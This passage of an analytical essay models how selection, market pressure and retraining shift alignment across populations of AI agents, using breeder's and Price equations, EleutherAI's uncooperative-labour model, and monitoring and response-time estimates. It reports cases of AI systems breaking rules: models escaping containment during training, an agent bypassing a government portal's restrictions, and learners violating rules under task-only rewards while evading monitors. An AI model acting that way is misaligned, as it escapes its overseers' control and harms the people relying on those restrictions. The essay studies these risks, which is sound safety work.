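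The heritability calculated from the actual response fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 between generations 59 and 88, but the high-oil strain's gain fell only from 0.22 to 0.16 percentage points per generation. Dividing gain by heritability, the selected ears must have exceeded their generation's average by about 0.4 points at first and about 2 points later. This larger margin was possible because the ears had come to differ much more from one another, and it offset most of the fall in heritability.

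Extending the trend from the first nine generations gives 26.7% oil after 100 generations, which is close to the actual result. The same method fails badly for the low-oil strain, where it gives zero oil after about 22 generations and negative values after that. In fact, the strain's progress slowed to almost nothing as its oil content approached zero.

The breeders also tested whether the strains had run out of variation by taking some plants from each after 48 generations and selecting in the opposite direction. The high-oil plants responded, so they still had plenty of variation. Maize has an advantage over copied software here, because sexual reproduction keeps recombining its genes.

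Other traits changed too. Between generations 65 and 100, starch in the high-oil strain fell from 43.5% to 33.6% of the kernel. That was predictable because oil and starch compete for space and are negatively correlated. Protein is more puzzling because it rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both oil strains over the first 70 generations, whether breeders were selecting for more oil or less. A correlation between oil and protein can't explain that. Developers who bred models for honesty should likewise keep measuring the values they weren't selecting for.

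Selection can also have side effects when individuals are tested in the wrong setting. Hens that share a cage may peck each other to death, and a hen can lay well partly by harming her neighbours. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, therefore put each family in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

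Meanwhile, commercial breeders had continued to select hens from the same stock for their individual output in single cages. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports a comparison of the lines about 20 years after researchers took their first sample. The commercial hens laid the most eggs when they lived alone. In cages of twelve, without beak trimming, 89% of them died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of the group-selected ones.

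This is again selection within and between groups, and the breeder chooses whether to select individuals or whole groups. A developer who tests agents one at a time and then deploys them in teams would repeat the commercial breeders' mistake. Testing whole teams and keeping or rejecting each one as a unit works better, although each team then counts as only one candidate.

### Selecting a model's training data

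A 2026 experiment applied the breeder's equation to language models that learn from their own selected answers. The experimenter calls the study of such feedback loops "value dynamics". The models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, are small by current standards. Fine-tuning first gave each model one of two values, a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code.

Then, in each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The model trained on those, and the experimenter measured its value again on prompts it had not trained on. For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's descriptions of its own coding habits were, so the experiment did not test the model's code.

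The prediction rule uses two measurements. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt. *Agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The rule is

expected change = spread × agreement

For example, if 40% of a model's answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.4, and the agreement is 0.5, then the share should rise by about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, to about 60% in the next round. This is the breeder's equation with a heritability of 1. It omits selection intensity, but this makes little difference because keeping the best two of six gives an intensity of about 0.95, which is close to 1.

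Both parts of the rule fit the data reasonably well. The product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set of six. The average value of the kept answers predicted the model's next measured value with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change.

The forecasts for whole runs were more impressive. The experimenter predicted the final value from first-round measurements alone with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Assuming no change is a weak baseline, because the loops were meant to change values, and a guess that only got the direction right would also have beaten it. The forecast's error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, which is a more useful finding than the win over that baseline.

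Values moved mostly in the first rounds and then levelled off. Loss of spread among the answers would produce this pattern, because a judge can't select for caution if every answer is to take a gamble. For a yes-or-no choice like this, the spread can be as high as 0.5 when answers are evenly divided, but no more than 0.1 when 99% of them are the same.

The experimenter used this in one of two interventions. In a run that had stalled because the answers were too similar, adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In the other, a gambling model had climbed almost to the top of the scale. Replacing its judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answers changed the agreement to −1 and reversed the trend. Each intervention was a single run, so neither shows how reliably the method works.

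Agreement is harder to control than spread because it depends on which answers the judge sees, and training keeps changing those. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, agreement drifted enough that the value rose in some runs and fell in others. The loops were also short and used one simple kind of training on two narrow values. Still, a developer could measure spread and agreement before training on any of the selected answers, so checking where a training loop is heading takes little effort.

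### Correction against market pressure

Nobody else was selecting in that experiment, but a developer who selects for alignment in a competitive market may find that customers and rivals keep favouring other traits. Adding a correction rate to the replicator equation shows how much effort the developer needs to keep alignment from declining.

Let x be the aligned share and s the disadvantage of aligned agents. In each generation, selection first lowers the share to

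y = x(1 − s)/(1 − sx)

Retraining then makes a fraction μ of the aligned agents unaligned, while people find and realign a fraction γ of the unaligned ones. The next share is

(1 − μ)y + γ(1 − y)

Setting this equal to x and solving for γ gives the correction rate that keeps the aligned share where it is:

γ = sx + μ(1 − s)x/(1 − x)

At any higher rate, the share rises. The first part of the formula offsets selection and is never more than s. The second part offsets copying errors. It grows very large as x approaches 1, because nearly every agent can still become unaligned and few unaligned agents remain to correct.

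| Aligned share to maintain | s = 0.05, no copying errors | s = 0.05, 0.1% errors | s = 0.05, 1% errors | s = 0, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 13% | 9% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 14% | 99% | 99% |

Each entry is the percentage of unaligned agents that people must realign in every generation. To keep 99% of agents aligned despite a 1% error rate, people would have to realign practically all the unaligned ones, even without market pressure, because each round of copying errors produces about as many unaligned agents as the target allows in total.

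These figures complicate an argument that people should change incentives before they add oversight. The argument treats a population's average goal as something that selection pulls away from a target and correction pulls back. If V is the variance of the agents' goals, g is how strongly straying from the target pays, and γ is the fraction of the gap that correction closes per generation, the average settles at a distance of

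gap = Vg/γ

Halving the gap through oversight requires doubling the correction for as long as the selection pressure lasts. Narrowing the range of goals also shrinks the gap, but sacrifices useful variety. If wrong goals no longer give agents an advantage, g falls to zero and the gap closes completely, so by this argument money is better spent on removing that advantage.

The formula alone doesn't support that ranking. Halving g and doubling γ have the same effect on the gap, so the better choice depends on the resources each would take, which the formula doesn't include. The formula also leaves out changes from retraining. In the earlier three-type example, selection lowered the average value score by 0.044 in a generation and retraining lowered it by 0.02. If both continued at those rates and correction closed a fifth of the gap each generation, the average would settle 0.32 below the target.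 Doubling correction would reduce that gap to 0.16, compared with 0.21 for halving selection and 0.10 for removing selection entirely.

Incentives can also depend on oversight. Under Lo and Zhao's rule, rewards for alignment have to be larger when people misjudge more often which agents are aligned. The rewards also have to continue in every generation, as correction does. Reducing the disadvantage of being aligned avoids both problems, because nobody has to identify the aligned agents and the reduction lasts.

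A test of the formula on language-model agents had too little statistical power to confirm or refute it. It is sounder to find out first how faithfully retraining preserves the value. If 0.1% of aligned agents lose it per generation, eliminating a 5% disadvantage would reduce the correction needed at 90% alignment by more than four fifths. If 1% lose it, the reduction is less than a third, and improving retraining is more urgent.

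### How long learned conduct lasts

Developers often continue training a model after teaching it how to behave, and the later training may reward it only for finishing tasks. Brennan and colleagues ask how long good conduct would last under such training. They use *socialization* to mean learning from human rewards and *sandbox* to mean a setting where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is complete.

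Their simplest learner counts. For each kind of situation, it keeps track of how often people have rewarded finishing the task and how often they have rewarded obeying a rule, and it divides its copies between the two actions in the same proportion. It starts with one imaginary observation of each. Suppose people reward the rule H times in a row, and a sandbox then rewards the task n times. The fraction of copies that break the rule is

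(1 + n)/(2 + H + n)

The chance of a violation reaches one half when the learner has had as much sandbox training (n) as human training (H), so reversing its usual behaviour takes as much training as establishing it did. The first violation comes much sooner. While n is small compared with H, the chance of a violation in each round is roughly n/H, and these chances add up to about n²/(2H) over n rounds. If an evaluator checks one copy per round, a violation becomes more likely than not after about 1.2√H rounds.

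| Rounds of human training | Sandbox rounds until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox rounds until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Making human training 100 times longer thus delays the first violation by a factor of only about nine. Deploying many copies shortens the delay further. If 100 copies act in every round, at least one will probably have broken the rule by the fourth sandbox round, even after 1,000 rounds of human training.

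The protection depends on the learner's memory. If a learner moves a tenth of the way towards whatever each round rewards, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long people trained it beforehand. Such a learner keeps up better when people's wishes change, but people have to keep giving it feedback.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks, which they first trained on about 139 human rounds per situation. One network learned to predict which action people would reward. When it kept training on its whole history, it broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 sandbox rounds, close to the 14% that the counting formula gives. When it trained only on the newest observation, it broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds.

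A different network, which learned to repeat whatever had earned it a reward, kept obeying the rule throughout the sandbox when it had full rehearsal. But after human training, when the researchers tested it on a task worth twice as much as any it had seen, it broke the rule 69% of the time. Resistance to retraining evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It is unknown whether large language models behave like either network, and Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to find out.

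Developers could instead build in a prohibition that no later training can change. In the model, this is the extreme case of a learner that starts with very many imaginary observations favouring the rule. The table shows the chance that a deployment of 100 copies lasts for 139 rounds. In the middle column, people never want the rule broken, and a single violation ends the deployment. In the right-hand column, people want the task done despite the rule in 5% of rounds, and the deployment ends after any such round in which no copy does the task.

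| Imaginary observations in favour of the rule | Rule always right | Rule wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition works better than learning when developers are sure of the rule, especially if one violation would be disastrous. Learning works better when they might be wrong and can survive some violations. Neither is safe when they might be wrong and a single violation would end the deployment.

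Prohibitions do badly in the right-hand column because it assumes that a copy that refuses at the wrong moment leaves no successors. Real customers often tolerate an unnecessary refusal. Brennan and colleagues show that if refusing copies keep some of their successors, always obeying the rule can be the fastest-growing behaviour even when people occasionally want an exception. A learner can then obey without exception until the evidence against the rule passes a threshold. In a sandbox, the time before its first violation grows in proportion to the length of its human training, rather than to the square root of that length.

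## Would people have time to notice and respond?

Retraining, rewards and deliberate selection can restore a declining value, but only once someone has noticed the decline. A response has three stages, each of which takes time. *Detection* lasts from the start of the decline until people have good evidence of it, *decision* lasts until they agree on what to do, and *effect* lasts until the action stops the decline. Selection continues through all three, so by the end the value has declined further than when people first noticed.

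### How long a decline stays hidden

Suppose a population is 95% aligned, aligned agents have a disadvantage of s = 0.05, and a survey each generation estimates the aligned share with a standard error of two percentage points. A fall of four points, to 91%, would be just detectable. That fall takes about 12 generations by the displacement formula, and the fall from 95% to 50% takes about 57.

| Length of a generation | Until the fall is visible | Until half are aligned | Time in between |
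|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 years | 29 years | 23 years |
| Two months | 2 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| One week | 12 weeks | 57 weeks | 45 weeks |
| One day | 12 days | 57 days | 45 days |

The fall becomes visible after about a fifth of the time it takes to reach half, whatever the value of s. Stronger selection therefore produces evidence sooner, but shortens the time left to act on it in the same proportion.

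Twelve generations is slightly optimistic, because a survey with this error would miss a true four-point fall about half the time. If the starting figure of 95% also came from such a survey, the error in the difference would be 2.8 points, and a convincing fall would take about 16 generations.

A larger survey would detect the decline sooner. Surveying about 120 independent agents gives a standard error of two points. Surveying 12,000 reduces the error to 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect the decline within two generations. But copies of one model are not independent of each other, so adding more of them reduces the error less, and no sample is large enough if unaligned agents pass the survey's test.

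People usually make decisions on a calendar schedule, so the same delay can be harmless or disastrous depending on how long a generation lasts. Suppose people need 18 months to act after they see the four-point fall. When they act, the aligned share is still 90% if generations last six months, but 16% if they last one week.

The effect stage can be just as long. If the response gives aligned agents an advantage that raises their odds as fast as the old disadvantage lowered them, getting back to 95% takes as many generations as the decline did. In the six-month case, that takes nearly eight years from the start of the response.

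### EleutherAI's two pools of AI labour

The survey example uses a fixed detection procedure and leaves out any correction before people decide to act. Real developers continually look for misbehaviour and fix it, with help from AI systems that may themselves misbehave. EleutherAI built its 2026 model around this feedback.

The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Human labour also contributes, but it stays constant while AI labour grows. People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which is called *leakage* in the model. Uncooperative AI also builds more uncooperative AI. The model represents monitoring and evasion only as two totals that grow over time, and their ratio determines the fraction of misbehaviour that developers know about.

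Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour. The central equation is

q′ = γ(Fᵤ/F − q)

where F is all new production of AI labour and Fᵤ is the part that ends up uncooperative. The share moves towards the fraction of new production that the uncooperative pool captures, and γ sets how quickly old systems give way to new ones. Uncooperative production is

Fᵤ = (1 − fraction corrected) × (leakage + k × q)

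where k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour.

The prime in q′ means change per unit of AI growth, not per month. One unit is the time AI labour takes to grow 2.7-fold. In the central estimate, AI labour doubles every five months, so one unit is about seven months.

Developers must find a problem before they can fix it, so correction lags behind detection. EleutherAI estimated the lag from five of Anthropic's model reports, which include scores for known kinds of misbehaviour in successive models. The scores halved about every four months. At that rate, developers have fixed about 56% of the problems they know about. If they know about half of all misbehaviour, they have fixed about 28% of it.

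The other main estimates are rougher:

- *Initial uncooperative share: 5%.* OpenAI's monitors and Google DeepMind's simulated audits found misbehaviour in very roughly 2.5% of cases, and EleutherAI assumes that they catch half of it.
- *Leakage: 0.062.* This is the rate that would keep the present share roughly steady, given everything else in the model. EleutherAI uses it for both people and cooperative AI.
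- *Self-propagation: k = 1.* Neither pool reproduces itself better than the other. EleutherAI has little evidence on this and treats equality as a starting point.

These numbers show why the share can be steady today and still rise later. The table applies the equation at q = 5%, once with today's human labour, which EleutherAI puts at five times AI labour, and once with no human labour. Amounts are relative to total AI labour.

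| | Today | Without human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.369 | 0.059 |
| Uncooperative labour reproducing itself | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Uncooperative production after correction | 0.302 | 0.078 |
| All new production | 5.92 | 0.98 |
| Uncooperative share of new production | 5.1% | 8.0% |

Today, uncooperative work makes up about the same fraction of new production as of existing labour, so that fraction changes little. People produce uncooperative AI only by accident, but uncooperative AI also reproduces itself, and this second source matters more as human labour becomes a smaller share of all labour. The uncooperative share then rises even though neither people nor AI systems have become more careless.

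### Where the uncooperative share settles

With these estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25%. AI labour matches human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years later, the share crosses 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the start of high risk. It doesn't pass 20% until more than five years after AI labour matches human labour.

The rise from 5% to 10% takes about 28 months from the model's starting point. In the replicator equation, the same rise would require a reproductive advantage (s) of about 0.15 per six-month generation. The model with leakage produces it without any such advantage, because leakage keeps adding uncooperative labour.

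EleutherAI looked for single changes that would keep the share below 10% in the long run.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage | About half the estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation of uncooperative labour | About 30% weaker |
| More monitoring | About three times as much |
| Faster fixing of known misbehaviour | About six times as fast |

EleutherAI treats the first two mainly as ways the world might turn out safer than its estimates, and the last two as things developers could pay for. Faster fixing would help least, since even instant fixes would leave the share at about 8% because nobody can fix a problem before finding it. Reducing the initial share or making human developers more careful doesn't help in the long run, because the population drifts back to the same level.

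According to the model's equations, the plateau disappears if uncooperative labour has a reproductive advantage of about 4%, and the uncooperative share then rises to 100%. The 5% disadvantage for aligned agents in the survey example would be enough to cause this. That makes k one of the most important numbers in the model, but nobody has measured it.

The calibration assumes that all misbehaviour propagates itself. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The 25% figure is therefore better read as a possible outcome than as a forecast.

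The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster growth makes the same changes happen sooner. EleutherAI considers doubling times of three to seven months plausible, and over that range the share would reach 10% between 17 and 39 months after the start. But this holds only if fixing speeds up too. If AI labour doubled every three months and known misbehaviour still took four months to halve, fixing would fall behind growth, and the share would rise to 100% according to the same equations.

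Delay does little permanent damage in this model. Tripling the monitoring after the uncooperative share has reached 25% still eventually brings that share back below 10%, because its long-run level depends on the current rates and not on history. This offers limited reassurance, since EleutherAI's model leaves out the reasons why delay might be dangerous. A large uncooperative pool could work against the cooperative one, or there could be too much misbehaviour for the cooperative pool to correct. EleutherAI considers the model less informative above 10% for such reasons.

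### Why observed misbehaviour can warn but not reassure

Developers don't see the uncooperative share. They see the part of it that their monitoring catches:

observed rate = fraction caught × uncooperative share

An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that monitors catch half of a 5% share or a quarter of a 10% share, so the true share could double without changing the observed rate if the fraction caught halved. But if the monitors don't raise false alarms, the true share can't be lower than the observed rate, so an observed rate of 20% would mean that the true share is above 10%.

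A rising share of uncooperative labour usually shows up in the observed rate. Uncooperative labour has to exist for a while before it can do much to weaken monitoring, and at first its effect is small compared with that of AI systems growing larger and more complex. On the central path, the observed rate would rise from 2.5% to about 8% by the time the true share reaches 25%, even though monitoring would by then catch a third of misbehaviour instead of half.

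EleutherAI tested how informative the trend is by sampling many combinations of parameters. In 35% of the resulting futures, the uncooperative share stays below 10% in the long run. The table shows how that chance changes once people compare observed misbehaviour with today's level.

| Time of the comparison | Observed rate no higher than today's | Observed rate higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
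| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

Even after a good reading at the later date, about one in five futures turns out badly. EleutherAI also found that every good path has a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely, so no record of low misbehaviour, however long, can rule out the bad path. Observed rates can sometimes rule out a good path, though, because many bad paths don't resemble any good one. By the time AI labour matches human labour, a third of all the sampled paths already differ from every good path by more than a percentage point.

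The later reading is more accurate, but waiting for it uses up most of the available time. At the central growth rate, AI labour takes about 12 months to go from matching human labour to five times as much, and the central path crosses 10% only five months after that.

Sudden failures are easier to see. EleutherAI modelled a version of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one new AI system turns out to be almost entirely uncooperative, by abruptly raising leakage to 0.9. Observed misbehaviour jumped before monitoring had time to deteriorate. But such a failure is much harder to correct. At that leakage, holding the share to just over 10% required a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and fixing.

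Short bursts are also a problem. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time, the fraction of futures that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 20–29%, depending on how large and extreme the fluctuations were. A quiet period doesn't make up for an equally long period of unusually successful propagation.

### Response times in 2026

The fastest responses on record were to single models that did something they were not supposed to do. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

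Fortune (2026) reported that procedures OpenAI had announced in August allowed 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the run. The alert in this case came well within its 30 minutes, but stopping the run took about five times as long as the procedures allowed.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its research models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone or something needs to detect the problem and give the instruction.

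OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. A pause can delay displacement by no more than the length of the pause. If every developer had stopped copying and retraining for those 11 days, the whole decline in the survey example would have happened 11 days later. That delay is 6% of a generation if generations last six months, or about one and a half generations if they last a week. The pause applied only to OpenAI, so its competitors could continue.

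What people do during a pause matters more. OpenAI closed the security gap and decided not to resume training the model involved. It plans a new run with better alignment instead. That removes a lineage, which selects against the behaviour. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Outsiders can learn of a problem long after the developer's own monitors detect it. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. For anyone outside the company who relied on disclosure, detection would have taken about three months longer.

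New model releases are the next-fastest way to respond, because a developer can change a model's values in the next version. GPT-6 Astra was already out when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covered it on September 11, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about two months later, in mid-November. EleutherAI counts only major releases, which come about every six months.

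Each release also gives developers a chance to hold a model back. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, a version between those two, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Unlike a survey or a law, a review before every release keeps pace with the generations it is supposed to control, because developers who release models twice as often also review them twice as often. But each review examines only one model. If two approved models compete and customers gradually move to the less aligned one, reviewers would find nothing new, because neither model has changed.

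Legislation is much slower. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the US Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the later proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

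The next table compares these delays with the speed of displacement. It gives the shortest generation length that would let the response begin before the aligned share falls to half, counting from when a survey detects the four-point fall. The second value of s comes from the earlier example of a winner-take-most market.

| Response | Delay | Shortest generation at s = 0.05 | Shortest generation at s = 0.42 |
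|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run by hand, as on September 20 | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Changing the next release | 2 months | 1.4 days | 2 weeks |
| A law that starts after 18 months | 18 months | 12 days | 4 months |
| The same law, if it takes a year to pass | 30 months | 20 days | 7 months |

With a 5% disadvantage and six-month generations, even the slowest response in the table begins decades before alignment falls to half. But under those conditions, hardly anyone would notice a decline for the first six years. With one-week generations, a changed release would still come in time, but a law would not. In the winner-take-most market, a law that took a year to pass would be too late even with six-month generations. If people target their help at aligned agents, as in Lo and Zhao's simulations, the population can take hundreds of generations to adjust, which would leave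 more time for any of these responses.

The 35-second halt is not in the table because it stops a research model, whereas displacement happens through many ordinary decisions by customers and developers, each of which may look harmless. Switching off one training run would not stop a trend in market share. Halting every unaligned agent would, but only if people could identify those agents, and finding them would be the slow part of the response.

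Legislators would have less time in EleutherAI's model than in the survey example. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the model's starting point, the Act's main measures would begin about ten months before the central path crosses 10%. If Congress waited for the first useful reading of the trend, which is available only when AI labour matches human labour, the measures would begin about a month after the crossing.

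## How far can these models forecast?

The last section compared response times with dates from the models, such as the 57 generations it takes the aligned share to fall from 95% to 50%. Such dates are the models' least reliable output. People also use population models to check whether an argument is consistent and to find out which parameters matter, and the models are much better suited to both.

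Checking an argument with these models requires no data. In Lo and Zhao's model, Samuel Butler's hope that machines would be kind to people because they depend on them fails at any parameter values, unless people favour the agents that help them. Finding which parameters matter requires only plausible ranges for them. EleutherAI mainly uses its model this way, and its ranges allow both good and bad outcomes. Forecasting a date requires accurate values for every parameter and a reason to think they will stay the same. Lo and Zhao consider their own parameters difficult to estimate, and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

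### Why the Price equation forecasts nothing by itself

Even with perfect data, the Price equation can't predict when a given change in values will happen. To calculate the change in average score over one generation, a researcher needs every system's fitness and the average score of its successors. The researcher can measure these only once the next generation exists, and by then comparing the two generations' average scores would give the same answer.

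Forecasting more than one step ahead with the equation requires information that its output doesn't include. Suppose two populations both have an average value score of 0.5. In the first, half the agents score 0.4 and half score 0.6, and in the second, half score 0 and half score 1. If each one-point increase in score lowers relative fitness by 0.2, the average falls by 0.002 in the first population and by 0.05 in the second, so knowing the average isn't enough to predict how it will change.

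Biologists call a model *dynamically sufficient* if it contains enough information to calculate one generation after another. As Rice explains in *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (2008), a population with only two types meets this condition easily, because the average determines the whole distribution. With more types, or with a trait that varies continuously, the modeller has to add an assumption, such as a normal distribution. The displacement formula can run for 90 generations because it assumes two types, exact copying and a constant s. The accuracy of its forecasts depends on those assumptions, which the Price equation does not justify.

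### The dispute over what the equation explains

Biologists agree on this much, but they have argued for years about whether the equation explains anything. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that the secret of winning is to score one more goal than the opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield wrote that people who use it can wrongly think they have modelled a system.

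Frank replied that he had called the Price equation a mathematical tautology years earlier, and that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. He pointed out that, given the same assumptions, the equation can follow a population through time as well as any other method. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defends it as a definition of selection, not a prediction. Such a definition can still help someone who is new to the subject.

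Van Veelen (2020) argues more specifically, in *The problem with the price equation*, that the equation's terms lose their meaning when nobody has specified how fitness depends on the trait. Van Veelen (2025) demonstrates this in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* with two artificial populations. An individual with a score of p leaves an average of 1 + p offspring in the first population and 1 + p² in the second. The usual regression version of the equation fits a straight line to fitness, which gave almost identical slopes of 0.982 and 0.984. The equation balanced exactly both times, but the true linear effect is 1 in the first population and 0 in the second, where fitness depends only on p².

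The slope of the fitted line can change with the population, even when the relationship between values and fitness stays the same. Suppose an AI agent with value score p has fitness 1 + p², and scores are spread evenly around their average. The slope is then twice the average, so it would be 0.2 in a population with an average score of 0.1 and 1.8 in one with an average of 0.9. A forecaster who measured the slope in the first population and applied it to the second would underestimate it by a factor of nine.

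Some biologists attribute such shifting slopes to dynamic insufficiency. Van Veelen argues instead that they are a sign of the wrong fitness model, and that a model is probably right if its coefficients stay constant as the population changes. Price made a similar complaint to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. He said the Price equation was less useful than he had thought because it did not separate selection pressure from properties of the population.

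Gardner replies that the equation never assumes a straight-line relationship. The slope multiplied by the variance gives the selection term for that generation exactly, however curved the true relationship is. This is correct, and it is enough to divide up a change that has already happened. But forecasting requires coefficients that will still hold in the next generation, so van Veelen's criticism matters more here.

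The two sides may be getting closer. One reviewer of the 2025 paper said it might help reconcile them, since van Veelen now offers a version of the approach he used to criticise. Another objected that his "generalized" Price equation applies to no more cases than the original, and van Veelen accepted the point. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) derives the Price equation as a product rule and argues that a related method of Fisher's can attribute change to causes.

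In his reply to the reviewers, van Veelen says that 12 studies set out to test Hamilton's rule in a form that is true by construction, so no result could have contradicted it. A study reporting that AI data "fit" the Price equation would repeat this mistake.

### How uncertainty about s grows

Even if every assumption holds, a small uncertainty about s makes the forecast much more uncertain. Suppose researchers know only that s lies between −0.01, which gives aligned agents a slight advantage, and 0.05. The table starts from a population that is 99% aligned.

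| s | After 10 generations | After 45 | After 90 | After 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.02 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 72.3% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 90.8% | 49.5% | 1.0% |

After 90 generations, the aligned agents' share may have risen slightly or fallen by half. After ten generations, the four cases differ by less than one percentage point, so early surveys would do little to distinguish them. The table's range for s is narrower than the −0.03 to 0.08 that current evidence on the alignment tax suggests. At s = 0.08, the aligned share would fall to half after 55 generations.

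Finding the sign of s is much easier than measuring s precisely enough to predict a date. If the 48,000-customer experiment proposed earlier gave an estimate of 0.05 per month, the 95% range would run from about 0.015 to 0.085. Across that range, the aligned share would take between 4 and 25 years to fall from 99% to 50%.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The figure of 90 generations also depends on several assumptions about the world, and each of them could fail.

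The advantage of unaligned agents, s, may shrink as they spread instead of staying constant. This happens in the Hawk–Dove game, and it could happen here if, for example, customers grow wary of unaligned agents. If s starts at 0.05 when 99% of agents are aligned and falls steadily to zero when 60% are, the aligned share is still about 75% after 90 generations and never drops below 60%.

*Many independent lineages.* Suppose one aligned model family has 60% of the market, another has 20%, and an unaligned family has the remaining 20%. If the largest family's developer withdraws it and its customers split equally between the other two, the aligned share drops from 80% to 50% at once. Selection would take 27 generations to cause the same drop if aligned models had a 5% disadvantage per generation. No estimate of the selection coefficient *s* could predict when a developer will make such a decision.

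The forecast assumes a fixed set of types. Harris expects no steady state among AI systems that design their successors, but even occasional new types would limit how far ahead the forecast holds. If each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a type that changes s, one will more likely than not appear within 14 generations and make the forecast out of date. The chance that none appears in all 90 generations is only 1%.

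These forecasts assume a stable environment, but new laws, customers and hardware prices could make the strength of selection, s, vary. Suppose the log-odds of alignment fall by 0.051 per generation on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each generation's variation is independent of the last, good and bad generations partly cancel out, and the 95% range for the aligned share after 90 generations is 13% to 86%. If each change lasts for ten generations, the range widens to 0.3% to 99.7%, which covers almost every possible share.

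The forecast assumes that developers do not react. If they realigned just 3% of unaligned agents per generation, the decline would stop at 60% aligned. A published forecast might prompt them to do so, which would make it useful but wrong. Reactions by the AI systems could make matters worse. Lo and Zhao mention that more capable systems might anticipate selection pressures or influence the institutions that evaluate them.

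These failures don't all push in the same direction, so a forecaster can't correct for them by simply making the estimate more cautious.

### Results that depend on the length of a generation

Some results depend on how the modeller divides time into cycles. One is Lo and Zhao's upper limit on the aligned share, p/c, discussed earlier. Shorter cycles reduce p but not c, because in the model every instance has to be replaced out of each cycle's resources. With three-month cycles, the loss from alignment therefore occurs four times a year.

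The balance between copying errors and selection, μ/s, barely depends on the length of the period used, as long as both rates cover the same period. If μ = 0.01 and s = 0.05 per six months, the yearly rates are about 0.02 and 0.098, and the unaligned share settles at roughly 20% either way.

A modeller can check whether a forecast depends on the chosen generation length by halving that length and converting every time-dependent rate to match. If the forecast changes, the generation length is an assumption about how the systems really get replaced, and it needs evidence like any other parameter. Choosing a length is awkward for AI because a company may retrain a model twice a year but start and stop copies of it every minute.

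### The record with viruses

Epidemiologists have tested models of this kind against real events. Researchers first developed them for seasonal influenza, estimating a strain's fitness from indirect signs such as mutations in the parts of its surface proteins that the immune system recognises. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had enough genetic sequences to estimate fitness directly from how fast each variant's share grew.

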